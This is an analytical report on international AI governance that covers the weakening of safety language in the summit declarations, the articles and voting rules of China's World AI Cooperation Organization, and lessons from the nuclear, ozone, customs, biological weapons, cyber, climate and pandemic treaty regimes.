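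Safety may have faded from the summit declarations because more governments had to accept the text. Bletchley's declaration, backed by 28 countries, warned of catastrophe, while the 89 countries in New Delhi endorsed trust and shared benefits. Texts negotiated at the UN give this explanation some support. At Bletchley, the United States and China had both acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI, but the American-led General Assembly resolution a few months later didn't mention it. The risk reappeared in the Paris Call, which had far fewer supporters.

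However, the three governments with the most influence over the early summits signed both the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. In 2023 they endorsed a warning of catastrophic harm, and in 2026 they accepted a text with a very different emphasis. The addition of new countries therefore can't fully explain the change. The American government had changed by then, and Vance's speech in Paris shows that it would probably have resisted a stronger safety text even if only ten countries had been negotiating.

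The hosts had their own reasons to shift attention away from safety. Macron promoted French technology at the Paris summit, and Vaishnaw told reporters that India had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments in New Delhi. A host that wants investment has good reason to invite as many governments as possible and to avoid a public argument about danger. Broad participation and weaker safety language would then both result from the host's aims, rather than one causing the other.

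The Council of the EU circulated a revised draft of the New Delhi text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), in which the number of countries was still blank but the opening sentences already matched those of the final version. This suggests that at least the opening was settled before India knew how many governments would sign. The countries that joined after the summit could not have weakened the text.

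The other reading is that the commitments were weak from the start. Bletchley's signatories encouraged openness and promised to cooperate, and Seoul's ministers promised to work on thresholds, but neither text required governments to impose anything on developers. The plan to agree on thresholds disappeared after Seoul, along with the public warning that made it urgent. Losing them matters, but much less than repealing a rule would.

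Four summits are too few to separate these explanations completely. The second explanation fits the record better, because the decline began in Paris, where one rich country hosted and another objected to regulation. Wider participation may matter more from now on. A host who wanted to restore Bletchley's warning in the main declaration would have to persuade 89 countries or accept that some would leave, which would look like failure.

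### What the Shanghai agreement requires

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but Caixin Global notes that WAICO is outside the UN system.

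Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement's main articles. Article 2 gives the organisation four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to all, to widen cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, to bridge the AI divide, and to address AI's risks together while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. Article 3 confines it to civilian AI and lists what it will do:

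- match members that need technology or services with members that can supply them;
- strengthen cooperation on capacity-building;
- align development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and share good practice;
- support joint science and an open-source ecosystem;
- promote global governance in line with the UN's work;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

None of the articles that Magliveras describes contains a safety duty. A government could ratify the agreement, pay its dues and attend every meeting without testing a model, reporting an incident or restricting a developer. Xinhua reported three days after the signing that membership would not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. That wording allows for necessary constraints, but the members have not agreed on any. They are on the first rung of the ladder of safety agreement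 because they have made a general promise to address risks but have not listed them.

WAICO's members could still go further. Its function of aligning rules and technical standards could cover tests for dangerous capabilities, and the Council, where members make decisions, can create subsidiary bodies, so a testing group would not need a new treaty. Magliveras even imagines WAICO producing legally binding principles on AI. That is speculation, since the functions listed in Article 3 are about coordinating and sharing and do not appear to include a power to impose rules on members.

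Article 7 tells the Council to seek consensus first. If every effort fails, it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided that at least two-thirds of all members attend. Rounding up, the smallest possible majorities are:

| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and everyone votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

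Magliveras puts the figure for 29 members at 13, but 13 out of 20 is 65%, slightly less than two-thirds. Magliveras also writes that with three members, one vote could carry a decision. That could happen only if the other member present abstained and the Council did not count abstentions as votes. The underlying concern is still reasonable, because two governments could run what is supposed to be a world organisation.

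Eighteen votes would come from fewer than half of the 38 members. A bloc that attends reliably could therefore sometimes outvote a larger group that doesn't, although it would need 26 votes if every member voted. The same rule could in principle let members adopt a safety standard that China disliked, since Magliveras mentions no veto. They may be reluctant to do so because China founded the organisation, hosts it and supplies much of the technology they joined to get.

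Under Article 9, members pay annual contributions based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes plus one for the least developed countries. This should keep membership affordable. Other governments, companies and individuals can also contribute if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. Cooperative projects can earn revenue too. An AI company could help fund a body that aligns the technical standards for its own products. The Council would have to decide whether this distorted the organisation's purposes, and some Council members might depend on the company's models.

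Under Article 10, any state can join WAICO, with no criteria beyond the Council's approval. This is almost the reverse of the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed, in which a state must show that it can enforce safety standards before it gets the benefits. WAICO's members join first and may agree on standards later. They can also leave with a year's notice under Article 17, so a demanding rule might lead some to leave.

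### Who has joined

The first 29 signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. No Western power signed. African countries made up more than a third of the signatories, although some experts in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought there were few African participants.

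Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

Ratification has been slower. Under Article 15, the agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and the foreign ministry said three days later that China was the first to do so, which left two more needed. Because only three are required, WAICO could start work soon, but the other signatories will have no treaty obligations to it until they ratify as well.

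Some countries on the list also belong to other international groups, so it does not divide neatly into Chinese and American camps. Kenya signed in Shanghai and is also a founding member of the international network of testing institutes. Kazakhstan, whose president wants to host a WAICO regional office, joined the American-led Pax Silica a few weeks before the ceremony. Some experts in the July discussion worried that WAICO and Pax Silica would together deepen the impression of a contest between two blocs. Governments like Kenya's and Kazakhstan's may prefer to take what each side offers, and they could carry testing methods from one group to the other if WAICO ever begins testing.

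### Supporters and critics

Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the governance initiative that Xi Jinping launched in 2023, and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI alone, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Caixin Global reports that at the launch he also asked for mutually recognised standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. The agreement doesn't provide these, but its function on rules and standards gives members a place to negotiate them.

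Other leaders at the launch were more interested in practical help. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted wider access to advanced models and computing power. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, wanted to use AI against fraud and human trafficking, which is a safety concern, though very different from frontier risk. These requests fit the argument that most states will join only what serves their development. They give less reason to think that members will soon press for limits on frontier models.

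Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, thinks the offer could appeal to developing countries that can't afford the best American models and are tired of following rules they didn't write. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Schaefer adds that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organisations were not particularly successful. Schaefer would want to see a broader membership before believing this one is gaining support.

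The harshest critics think WAICO will spread the wrong rules. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, expects it to make China's approach to AI, including deference to state control of information, seem normal. His reasoning in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) resembles the spillover theory. He argues that an organisation that trains officials, coordinates research and sets technical standards gradually shapes what people regard as good practice. If this is right, capacity-building can produce shared rules, but they will be the supplier's rules and may have little to do with preventing catastrophe.

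Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, suspects that WAICO mostly groups together things China already does with individual countries. Several experts in the July discussion also saw more optics than clear commitments. Blablová says WAICO could still make AI safer if it led to stricter testing of leading Chinese models. Studies have found some of these models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. Stricter testing would benefit people in many countries, since the Chinese models are cheap and increasingly popular.

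Xi's speech at the launch gives that hope some basis. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in the DigiChina forum that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but she doubts that he meant quite what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, sees a modest shift towards safety and links it to Chinese models catching up with the frontier. Lu's explanation counts against crediting WAICO with the shift, because China's leaders would have had the same reason for concern without proposing an organisation for developing countries.

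### What to look for by the end of 2028

More signatures would be weak evidence for either side, because joining costs little and imposes no safety duty. Ratifications would be somewhat better evidence, particularly from large countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, whose parliaments and ministries would have to decide that membership was worth paying for. If only a few small states had followed China after two years, Magliveras's worry that the organisation would have too few members would look justified.

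The 5,000 training places are also weak evidence of added value, since China could have offered them without a treaty. A better sign would be a project that members fund and manage together, such as a shared computing centre with its own rules on use. A programme that China designs, pays for and staffs would support Blablová's view, however many officials it trained.

When Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* presented it as a way to set standards on "safety, ethics and interoperability". A year later, Xinhua reported three priorities: capacity-building first, then practical cooperation in science and industry, and support for the UN's role in governance. If the Council has adopted no safety standard by the end of 2028, capacity-building will have displaced the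 original aim of setting standards, or at least delayed it. If it has adopted rules that mainly protect governments from criticism, that would support Caster's warning.

The most convincing evidence for the supporters would be a testing programme that covered the open-weight models most popular among members, published the failures and led at least one developer to fix or withhold a model. Many of those models come from Chinese companies, so the programme would also show whether members can make their main supplier follow a rule.

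## Earlier treaties in which help came with agreed rules

Members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization get help first and may agree on safety standards later. In three older regimes, on nuclear technology, the ozone layer and customs procedures, governments combined help with binding rules. People who want to trade AI access for safety commitments often use these regimes as models, but the three differ a lot in how they link help to rules and in whether the help or the rules came first.

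| Regime | Rule | Help | Link | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | States without nuclear weapons don't acquire them, and they accept inspections | Reactors, materials and training for peaceful uses | Members may supply only what inspectors will cover | Help began about 15 years before the treaty |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Members phase out listed chemicals by fixed dates | A fund pays developing countries' extra costs | Only members get the money, and they limit trade with outsiders | Rule first, fund three years later |
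| Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017 | Members simplify customs procedures | Equipment, training and grants | Some duties start only after a country has had time and help | Agreed together |

### Nuclear technology: help before the general rule

In December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries would share civilian nuclear technology through an international agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Its staff run technical cooperation projects and also apply safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material or misuses a civilian plant to make weapons (Brown, 2012, *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"*).

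At first, the rules covered only the equipment a country received, not the rest of its nuclear programme. A supplier would ask the recipient to promise to use a particular reactor peacefully, and sometimes to allow inspections of it. The recipient could still build another plant that no one inspected.

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked the reactor. Its used fuel contained plutonium, which Indian engineers extracted at their own plant. In May 1974, India exploded a device made with that plutonium and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion", which the agreement with Canada had not explicitly ruled out.

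By then the Non-Proliferation Treaty had set a general rule, but India had refused to sign the treaty, calling it discriminatory. It lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs, in return for a promise to negotiate on disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire one. Under Article III, they accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, including any they produce themselves. No member may supply them with nuclear material or specialised equipment unless safeguards will apply. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

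About 190 states belong to the treaty. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 before testing a weapon in 2006. The treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed low, because alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also held governments back.

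Inspectors have missed serious violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, but it has no power to punish violators and could only report the case to the UN Security Council. The agency's two jobs, promoting nuclear power and preventing its military use, can also conflict. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, writes that it is unclear which should take priority, and doubts that the system could react fast enough to a diversion of nuclear material.

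### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) is the most direct test of whether help can backfire. Its statistical analysis found that countries that had signed more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and eventually get the bomb, especially if they also faced threats to their security. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the likelihood. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help makes a weapons programme cheaper and gives leaders more confidence that it will succeed, and concludes that "'[p]roliferation-proof' nuclear assistance does not exist."

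Those agreements were between pairs of states. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help, which earlier research had overlooked. They found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps for making reactor fuel and dealing with it after use. This warning is narrower than Fuhrmann's, since much of the agency's help goes to medicine and farming.

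Neither study could assign help at random, so the causation might run the other way. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training. In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), four specialists responded to Fuhrmann in the same journal. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had argued separately that the danger comes mainly from sensitive help, such as plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium.

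Hymans (2011) argues that civilian nuclear cooperation can often slow a developing country's progress towards a bomb. Contacts abroad make it easier for its scientists to emigrate, which weakens a weapons programme. Because the main case is Yugoslavia under Josip Broz Tito, the paper is better evidence that this can happen than that it usually does.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* offers a different reason for optimism. A civilian programme improves a country's technical capacity, but it also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Both effects depend on other governments watching and being willing to act. The finding therefore supports giving help under a working rule, but is less reassuring about help given before such a rule exists.

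Suppliers have not always been willing to act. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that strategic interests, such as strengthening an ally, explained them much better than concern about proliferation did. After India's nuclear test, the main suppliers formed a group to tighten export rules, and in 1992 they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear material. In 2008 they exempted India, which the United States wanted as a partner. The United States and China also choose whom to supply with AI partly for strategic reasons, so they could exempt a partner from a safety condition in the same way.

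### Ozone: a rule, and then the money to keep it

In the Montreal Protocol, governments set the rule first. Each member had to cut its production and consumption of listed chemicals by fixed percentages on fixed dates. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year could delay compliance by ten years. The treaty initially had no dedicated fund to help them, and China and India stayed out. Members created the Multilateral Fund in 1990, and China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

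The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of avoiding the banned chemical. If a refrigerator factory would spend $2 million on new equipment anyway, and equipment that works without chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) costs $2.5 million, the fund pays the extra $500,000. Paying only the difference limits the fund's spending and ties each payment to something an official can check.

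The link also protects recipients. The treaty recognises that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on money and technology reaching them. A government that can't comply because the help was inadequate can notify the other members, who must consider its case before they can start the usual non-compliance procedure against it.

The treaty penalized countries that did not join. Members had to stop buying the listed chemicals from non-members. Later, they also had to stop selling the chemicals to non-members and buying some products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Each new member made staying out more expensive. Every UN member state has now joined.

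According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. In 2016 they extended the same arrangements to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacement chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first HFC targets and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023. By October 2026, the fund had approved first-stage plans worth $174.5 million in 91 countries.

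This was cheap compared with AI proposals. The Multilateral Fund's listed three-year budgets for 1991 to 2023 total about $5.3 billion, or $160 million a year before adjusting for inflation. The lowest estimate for capacity-building from the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI was more than twice that annual amount.

Even so, members argue about the money. In July 2026, the treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027–2029. In November, members settled on $695 million, with only $360 million in new money and the rest left over from earlier budgets. The total is less than 60% of the panel's lower estimate, though the leftover money suggests that a lack of money was not the only thing slowing projects.

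Members report their own figures, but scientists can compare them with measurements of the air. In 2018, air samples showed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell. The atmosphere also still contains more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than governments' reports explain. At the November 2026 meeting, members encouraged countries to share measurements and asked for more research. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, many of which would be in the Global South, or on further measures against illegal trade.

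### Customs: duties that wait for help

The Trade Facilitation Agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) obliges members to make their borders faster and more predictable. They have to publish customs rules, for example, and let traders send documents before goods arrive. This takes computers, laboratories and trained officials, which many members lacked, so each developing country sorts the duties for itself:

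- Category A duties bind it at once, or after a year if it is one of the least developed countries.
- Category B duties bind it on a later date that it chooses.
- Category C duties also bind it later, but the country has said that it needs help first, and what kind.

If the help is late, a developing country can ask for more time, but it must normally do so at least 120 days before the deadline. A first extension of up to 18 months, or three years for one of the least developed countries, needs no approval. If the country still can't comply, a group of experts examines its case, and in the meantime other members can't take it to dispute settlement over that duty. The recipient doesn't have to comply until it gets the help, but no particular donor has to provide it. Donors promise only to facilitate help "on mutually agreed terms", a phrase that also protects owners of technology in the General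 Assembly's first AI resolution.

Kenya ratified the agreement in December 2015. It put 7.6% of the provisions in Category A, 22.7% in Category B and 69.7% in Category C, according to *Kenya*, its profile in the WTO's database. The system worked very differently across three of Kenya's Category C duties.

Under the duty on test procedures, an importer should be able to get a second test when a border laboratory rejects a shipment. Kenya originally hoped to meet this duty by February 2023, and asked for help to equip and accredit laboratories and to review its laws. In its *Notification of Arrangements and Progress in the Provision of Technical Assistance* (2023), Kenya reported that the EU and TradeMark Africa, an aid organisation, had helped its standards bureau set up laboratories, but that its livestock and fisheries departments still didn't have enough. The duty will not bind Kenya until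 June 2033.

The single window, a system that lets traders submit all their documents in one place, went much better. In February 2023, Kenya's deadline for it was also June 2033. That October, after donors had helped build parts of the system and connect it to other agencies, Kenya moved the deadline forward by almost ten years, to September 2023.

Kenya had until 30 June 2026 to meet the rule on processing documents before goods arrive, and the help it wanted included AI software to recognise the declarations. The agreement's assistance facility approved a grant for this in September 2025, but the facility's report, TFAF (2026), shows the work planned for 2026–2027, which runs past the deadline. In April 2026 Kenya notified the WTO that it needed more time.

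Many requests have no donor. The WTO's *Category C analysis* lists 23 Kenyan measures that need assistance; 14 have donors and eight do not. The facility approved only six of 13 eligible applications for implementation grants in 2025, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement*. In October 2026, several groups of developing countries told the WTO's trade facilitation committee that they were worried about the facility's future.

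The overall results still look good. WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026) reports that 162 of the 166 members have ratified the agreement. The rate of implementation commitments rose from 71.6% at the end of 2021 to 89.6% in December 2026, and from 34.2% to 72.3% in the least developed countries.

However, these percentages come from government notifications and can rise when a deadline passes. The WTO's *Rate of implementation commitments* (2026) put Kenya at 43.7% before the June 2026 deadline, and the WTO's database showed 92.4% on 4 August. Kenya had reported finishing some measures early, but the new figure also seems to include nine for which it had just asked for more time. Such requests are common. Members had made 364 by March 2026, about three quarters of them for Category C duties, according to Fibre2Fashion's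 *Total number of TFA ratifications stands at 162* (2026).

### What held the links together, and what AI has

All three regimes deal with conduct that officials can measure or observe. A customs officer can weigh a cylinder of CFCs, and the IAEA measures plutonium by the kilogram and treats about eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. Governments can also count AI chips and the computing operations in a training run. But limits on computing power go out of date as algorithms improve, while a kilogram of a given CFC does as much damage today as it did in 1987. An AI treaty would therefore need a way to revise its limits often.

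Substitutes made the ozone rule much easier to accept. A ban on CFCs created a market for replacements that chemical companies could sell, and people kept their refrigerators. A government that wants electricity can accept nuclear power in place of weapons, but one that wants protection from its neighbours needs something else, such as a powerful ally. With AI, a hospital or farm ministry can often use an existing or narrower model instead of a frontier one. A company racing to build the most capable model has no comparable substitute, because it wants to be ahead.

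AI governance is weakest on verifying compliance. Atmospheric measurements provide an independent check on the ozone treaty, nuclear inspectors have seals and cameras, and traders notice when a border post ignores the rules. WTO members raised eight concerns about particular practices at the October 2026 meeting, six of them from the United States. Large data centres are visible and need a lot of power, so a government could inspect them for unauthorised training. Tracking a finished model would be much harder, because anyone with a copy of its parameters can duplicate them and nothing goes missing from the original owner. Wasil and colleagues compared security agreements and concluded that effective verification will probably be a necessary foundation for any international AI agreement.

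Nuclear technology resembles AI in that the same technology and people can serve peaceful or dangerous ends. The nuclear treaty shows that countries will accept intrusive inspections partly in return for technology. The main argument against copying it is that it permanently divided states into those that may have the weapon and those that may not, which is what Pakistan's foreign minister meant by gatekeeping. AI is also spreading through private companies at low prices, so suppliers have less to withhold than they did when a reactor required a government's permission. The treaty's history also shows the risk of promising technology before agreeing on rules. Canada promised India the reactor 12 years before the treaty existed, and when governments wrote the rule, they could not make India accept it.

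The ozone treaty is a more encouraging example of what money can do. Its fund helped persuade the two largest developing countries to join, then paid for specific changes in factories. Its trade limits also show that penalties on non-members can work when most of the market is in member countries. But governments had first agreed on which chemicals to cut, while they still disagree about which AI risks matter. The few rich countries whose companies made most CFCs in 1987 also accepted limits themselves before paying anyone else. An AI fund modelled on this one would need the United States and China to accept limits first.

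The customs agreement requires the least of the leading powers and is probably the best model for oversight capacity. It lets a poor country accept a duty before it can carry it out, and it shows what help is missing. But governments gain from faster borders whatever their neighbours do, and thirteen developing countries even carried out 41 Category C measures with their own money. A country has much less reason to pay for a safeguard that mainly protects others, and endless extensions would be dangerous if the duty were to secure a powerful model. The method would work better for incident reporting and government purchasing rules. A country could start reporting serious incidents at once, apply purchasing rules in two years, and test models after donors had helped it build a laboratory. Negotiators would first have to write those duties down, because neither the UN's AI texts nor the Shanghai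 agreement contains a list for countries to sort.

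## Earlier regimes in which help went ahead while rules stayed disputed

In the nuclear, ozone and customs regimes, governments could attach help to a written rule. They mostly lack such a rule for AI, so AI governance today more closely resembles the regimes on biological weapons, cyberattacks, climate change and pandemics. In each of these four, governments agreed on general aims and promised help while still disagreeing about the hardest rule. Only the climate regime has since produced much stronger obligations, and help was at most part of the reason.

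### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but assigns no one to check that they comply. In 1992, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run a secret weapons programme in breach of the treaty, which it had helped to write. Even so, few countries have built such weapons. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, gives the treaty a major part of the credit in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026).

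Under Article X, members also promise to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology. Many developing countries think that richer members have neglected this promise and that export controls break it. Exporting countries want to remain free to refuse any sale that might help someone make a weapon. The treaty doesn't settle the argument. *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that no protocol defines the duty to cooperate, so each state decides for itself what it owes and whether it has complied.

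From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol that would have combined declarations and visits to laboratories with more cooperation under Article X. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks ran by consensus, so its refusal stopped them. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025), several delegates wanted to carry on without the Americans and could have done so under a different voting rule. The promise of more cooperation did not win over the United States because it would have been a donor.

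Members put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group with 60 meeting days over four years. The group is supposed to recommend two new bodies, one to review developments in science and one to organise cooperation and assistance. Negotiators treat the two as a package and have reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other.

Delegations had agreed on about half of the group's draft report in December 2025 and 75% by February 2026. By late August the figure was 93.5%, including text agreed only informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But agreement on each paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and the unresolved text includes some of the oldest disputes. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, by the American non-profit NTI, describes transfer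 controls as still deeply contested. Delegations also disagree about who may pay into a trust fund for assistance. In August, the United States resisted allowing donors that are not members of the treaty, such as the EU. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute unless the EU did too. The group's final session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026.

Even completely successful negotiations would not start inspections, because the verification paragraphs that negotiators were settling in August concerned what future discussions might cover. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) records a split in February over whether all verification measures would have to be legally binding. The cooperation body may not bring much new help either, since delegates have seldom asked how it could attract money that donors wouldn't have spent anyway.

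Some delegates now wonder privately whether to work instead through the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. It has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody would have to balance one new body against another. These delegates evidently see the link between help and safety as an obstacle. The quarrel over help explains only part of the delay, since the American refusal did the most damage in 2001 and Iran and Russia have raised the main objections in recent sessions. But after half a century, there is no sign that the promise of cooperation has made verification easier to agree on.

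### Cybersecurity: norms that states could ignore

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One was that a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure. On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Russia denies carrying out.

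A working group open to all UN members endorsed the norms in 2021 and added principles for capacity-building. Under these principles, help should be politically neutral, respond to the recipient's requests and come "without conditions". That phrase discourages the kind of bargain that supporters of conditionality want for AI. Training can still help governments follow the norms, because a government that can't trace hackers on its territory can't stop them. But it does little about the governments with the most skilled hackers, because lack of training isn't why they break the norms.

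The main dispute is about law. Russia, China and some others want a new binding treaty, while the United States and its allies have generally argued that existing international law applies and that states should work out how. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states with a published position on the question, although the African Union and the EU have also issued common positions for their members. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, helps governments write their own. This is a rare case of capacity-building that directly addresses the disputed rule. It should make the talks better informed, but a government that works out its position carefully may find that it disagrees with its neighbours more than it thought.

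In July 2025, governments agreed to make the talks permanent. Egriselda López of El Salvador co-chaired the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 and chaired the new body's first full meeting later that month. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* describes two thematic groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and the other on the capacities countries need to protect it and to implement what they have agreed. Neither group is devoted to international law, which delegations discuss in the full meeting. Delegations also argued about procedure, including whether states should be able to block outside organisations from taking part.

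It is hard to tell whether the norms changed what states do, because governments hide their cyberattacks and nobody can count the ones they decided against, but the visible evidence isn't encouraging. At the July meeting, states complained that others were using proxies to deny responsibility, and that it was getting harder to distinguish government operations from those of criminals and activist hackers. The clearest practical result is a directory of emergency contacts, open since 2024, which states can use without agreeing about the law. The talks began in small groups of government experts and now include all UN members in a permanent forum, but the legal dispute is about where it was when the norms were agreed eleven years ago.

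### Climate: stronger rules and late money

The 1992 climate convention committed its members to avoiding dangerous interference with the climate but didn't say how much warming was dangerous. Rich countries accepted a nonbinding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. They also promised to pay for developing countries' reports and for some of the extra cost of cutting emissions.

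The convention led to a binding rule fairly quickly. In 1995, its members decided that the existing commitments were inadequate, and in 1997 they adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which required rich countries to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels on average in 2008–2012. Help probably had little to do with this, because Kyoto set no limits for the developing countries that received it, and the amounts were still small. Because of this exemption, the United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified the protocol. A few months before Kyoto was adopted, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against joining any agreement that limited only rich countries' emissions. The protocol entered into force only in 2005, and world emissions kept rising.

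Money became central at the 2009 Copenhagen talks, where governments failed to agree on a full successor to the Kyoto Protocol. Rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 from public and private sources, "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation". This was a loose bargain: developing countries would get money and report more openly on what they were doing about emissions. The Paris Agreement of 2015 completed part of that bargain. Under it, every country, rich or poor, sets its own non-binding target, revises it every five years and reports under common rules.

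Of these four cases, the Paris Agreement is the best evidence that promised help can widen an agreement. Developing countries accepted duties in 2015 that they had refused in the 1990s, and many of them explicitly tied their targets to receiving finance. But the United States and China had announced their own targets together a year earlier, which probably did at least as much to make an agreement possible. In 2025, the UN Environment Programme expected warming of about 2.8°C under current policies, compared with 3–3.5°C when governments adopted Paris. Cheap solar panels and batteries account for much of that improvement.

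By the OECD's count, rich countries met their goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance two years late, mobilising $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022. Most of the public money was loans, and Oxfam put the real value of the help in 2022 at no more than $35 billion. One reason for the shortfall is that rich countries never agreed how to divide the sum among themselves, so no single government had clearly broken its word.

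Missing the target damaged trust, though it is hard to say by how much. In Glasgow in 2021, governments noted the failure "with deep regret", and developing countries have cited it in finance negotiations since. Three years later in Baku, rich countries agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries had wanted $1.3 trillion, and India's delegate called the result an "optical illusion". But no developing country has left the Paris Agreement over the money. Only the United States has left, withdrawing for the second time in January 2026.

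### Pandemics: an agreement waiting for its annex

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. Governments could not agree on how to exchange samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens for a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments, so they left this to an annex. Countries cannot start ratifying the agreement until the annex is finished, and 60 must ratify it before it takes effect.

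This has also held up the help. In an emergency, manufacturers are supposed to donate at least 10% of the relevant medical products and reserve another 10% for WHO at cost, but those clauses are also on hold pending the annex (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). Some capacity-building has continued separately through the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022. Its first two rounds awarded about $885 million for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers. The grants have not visibly brought the two sides closer on the annex.

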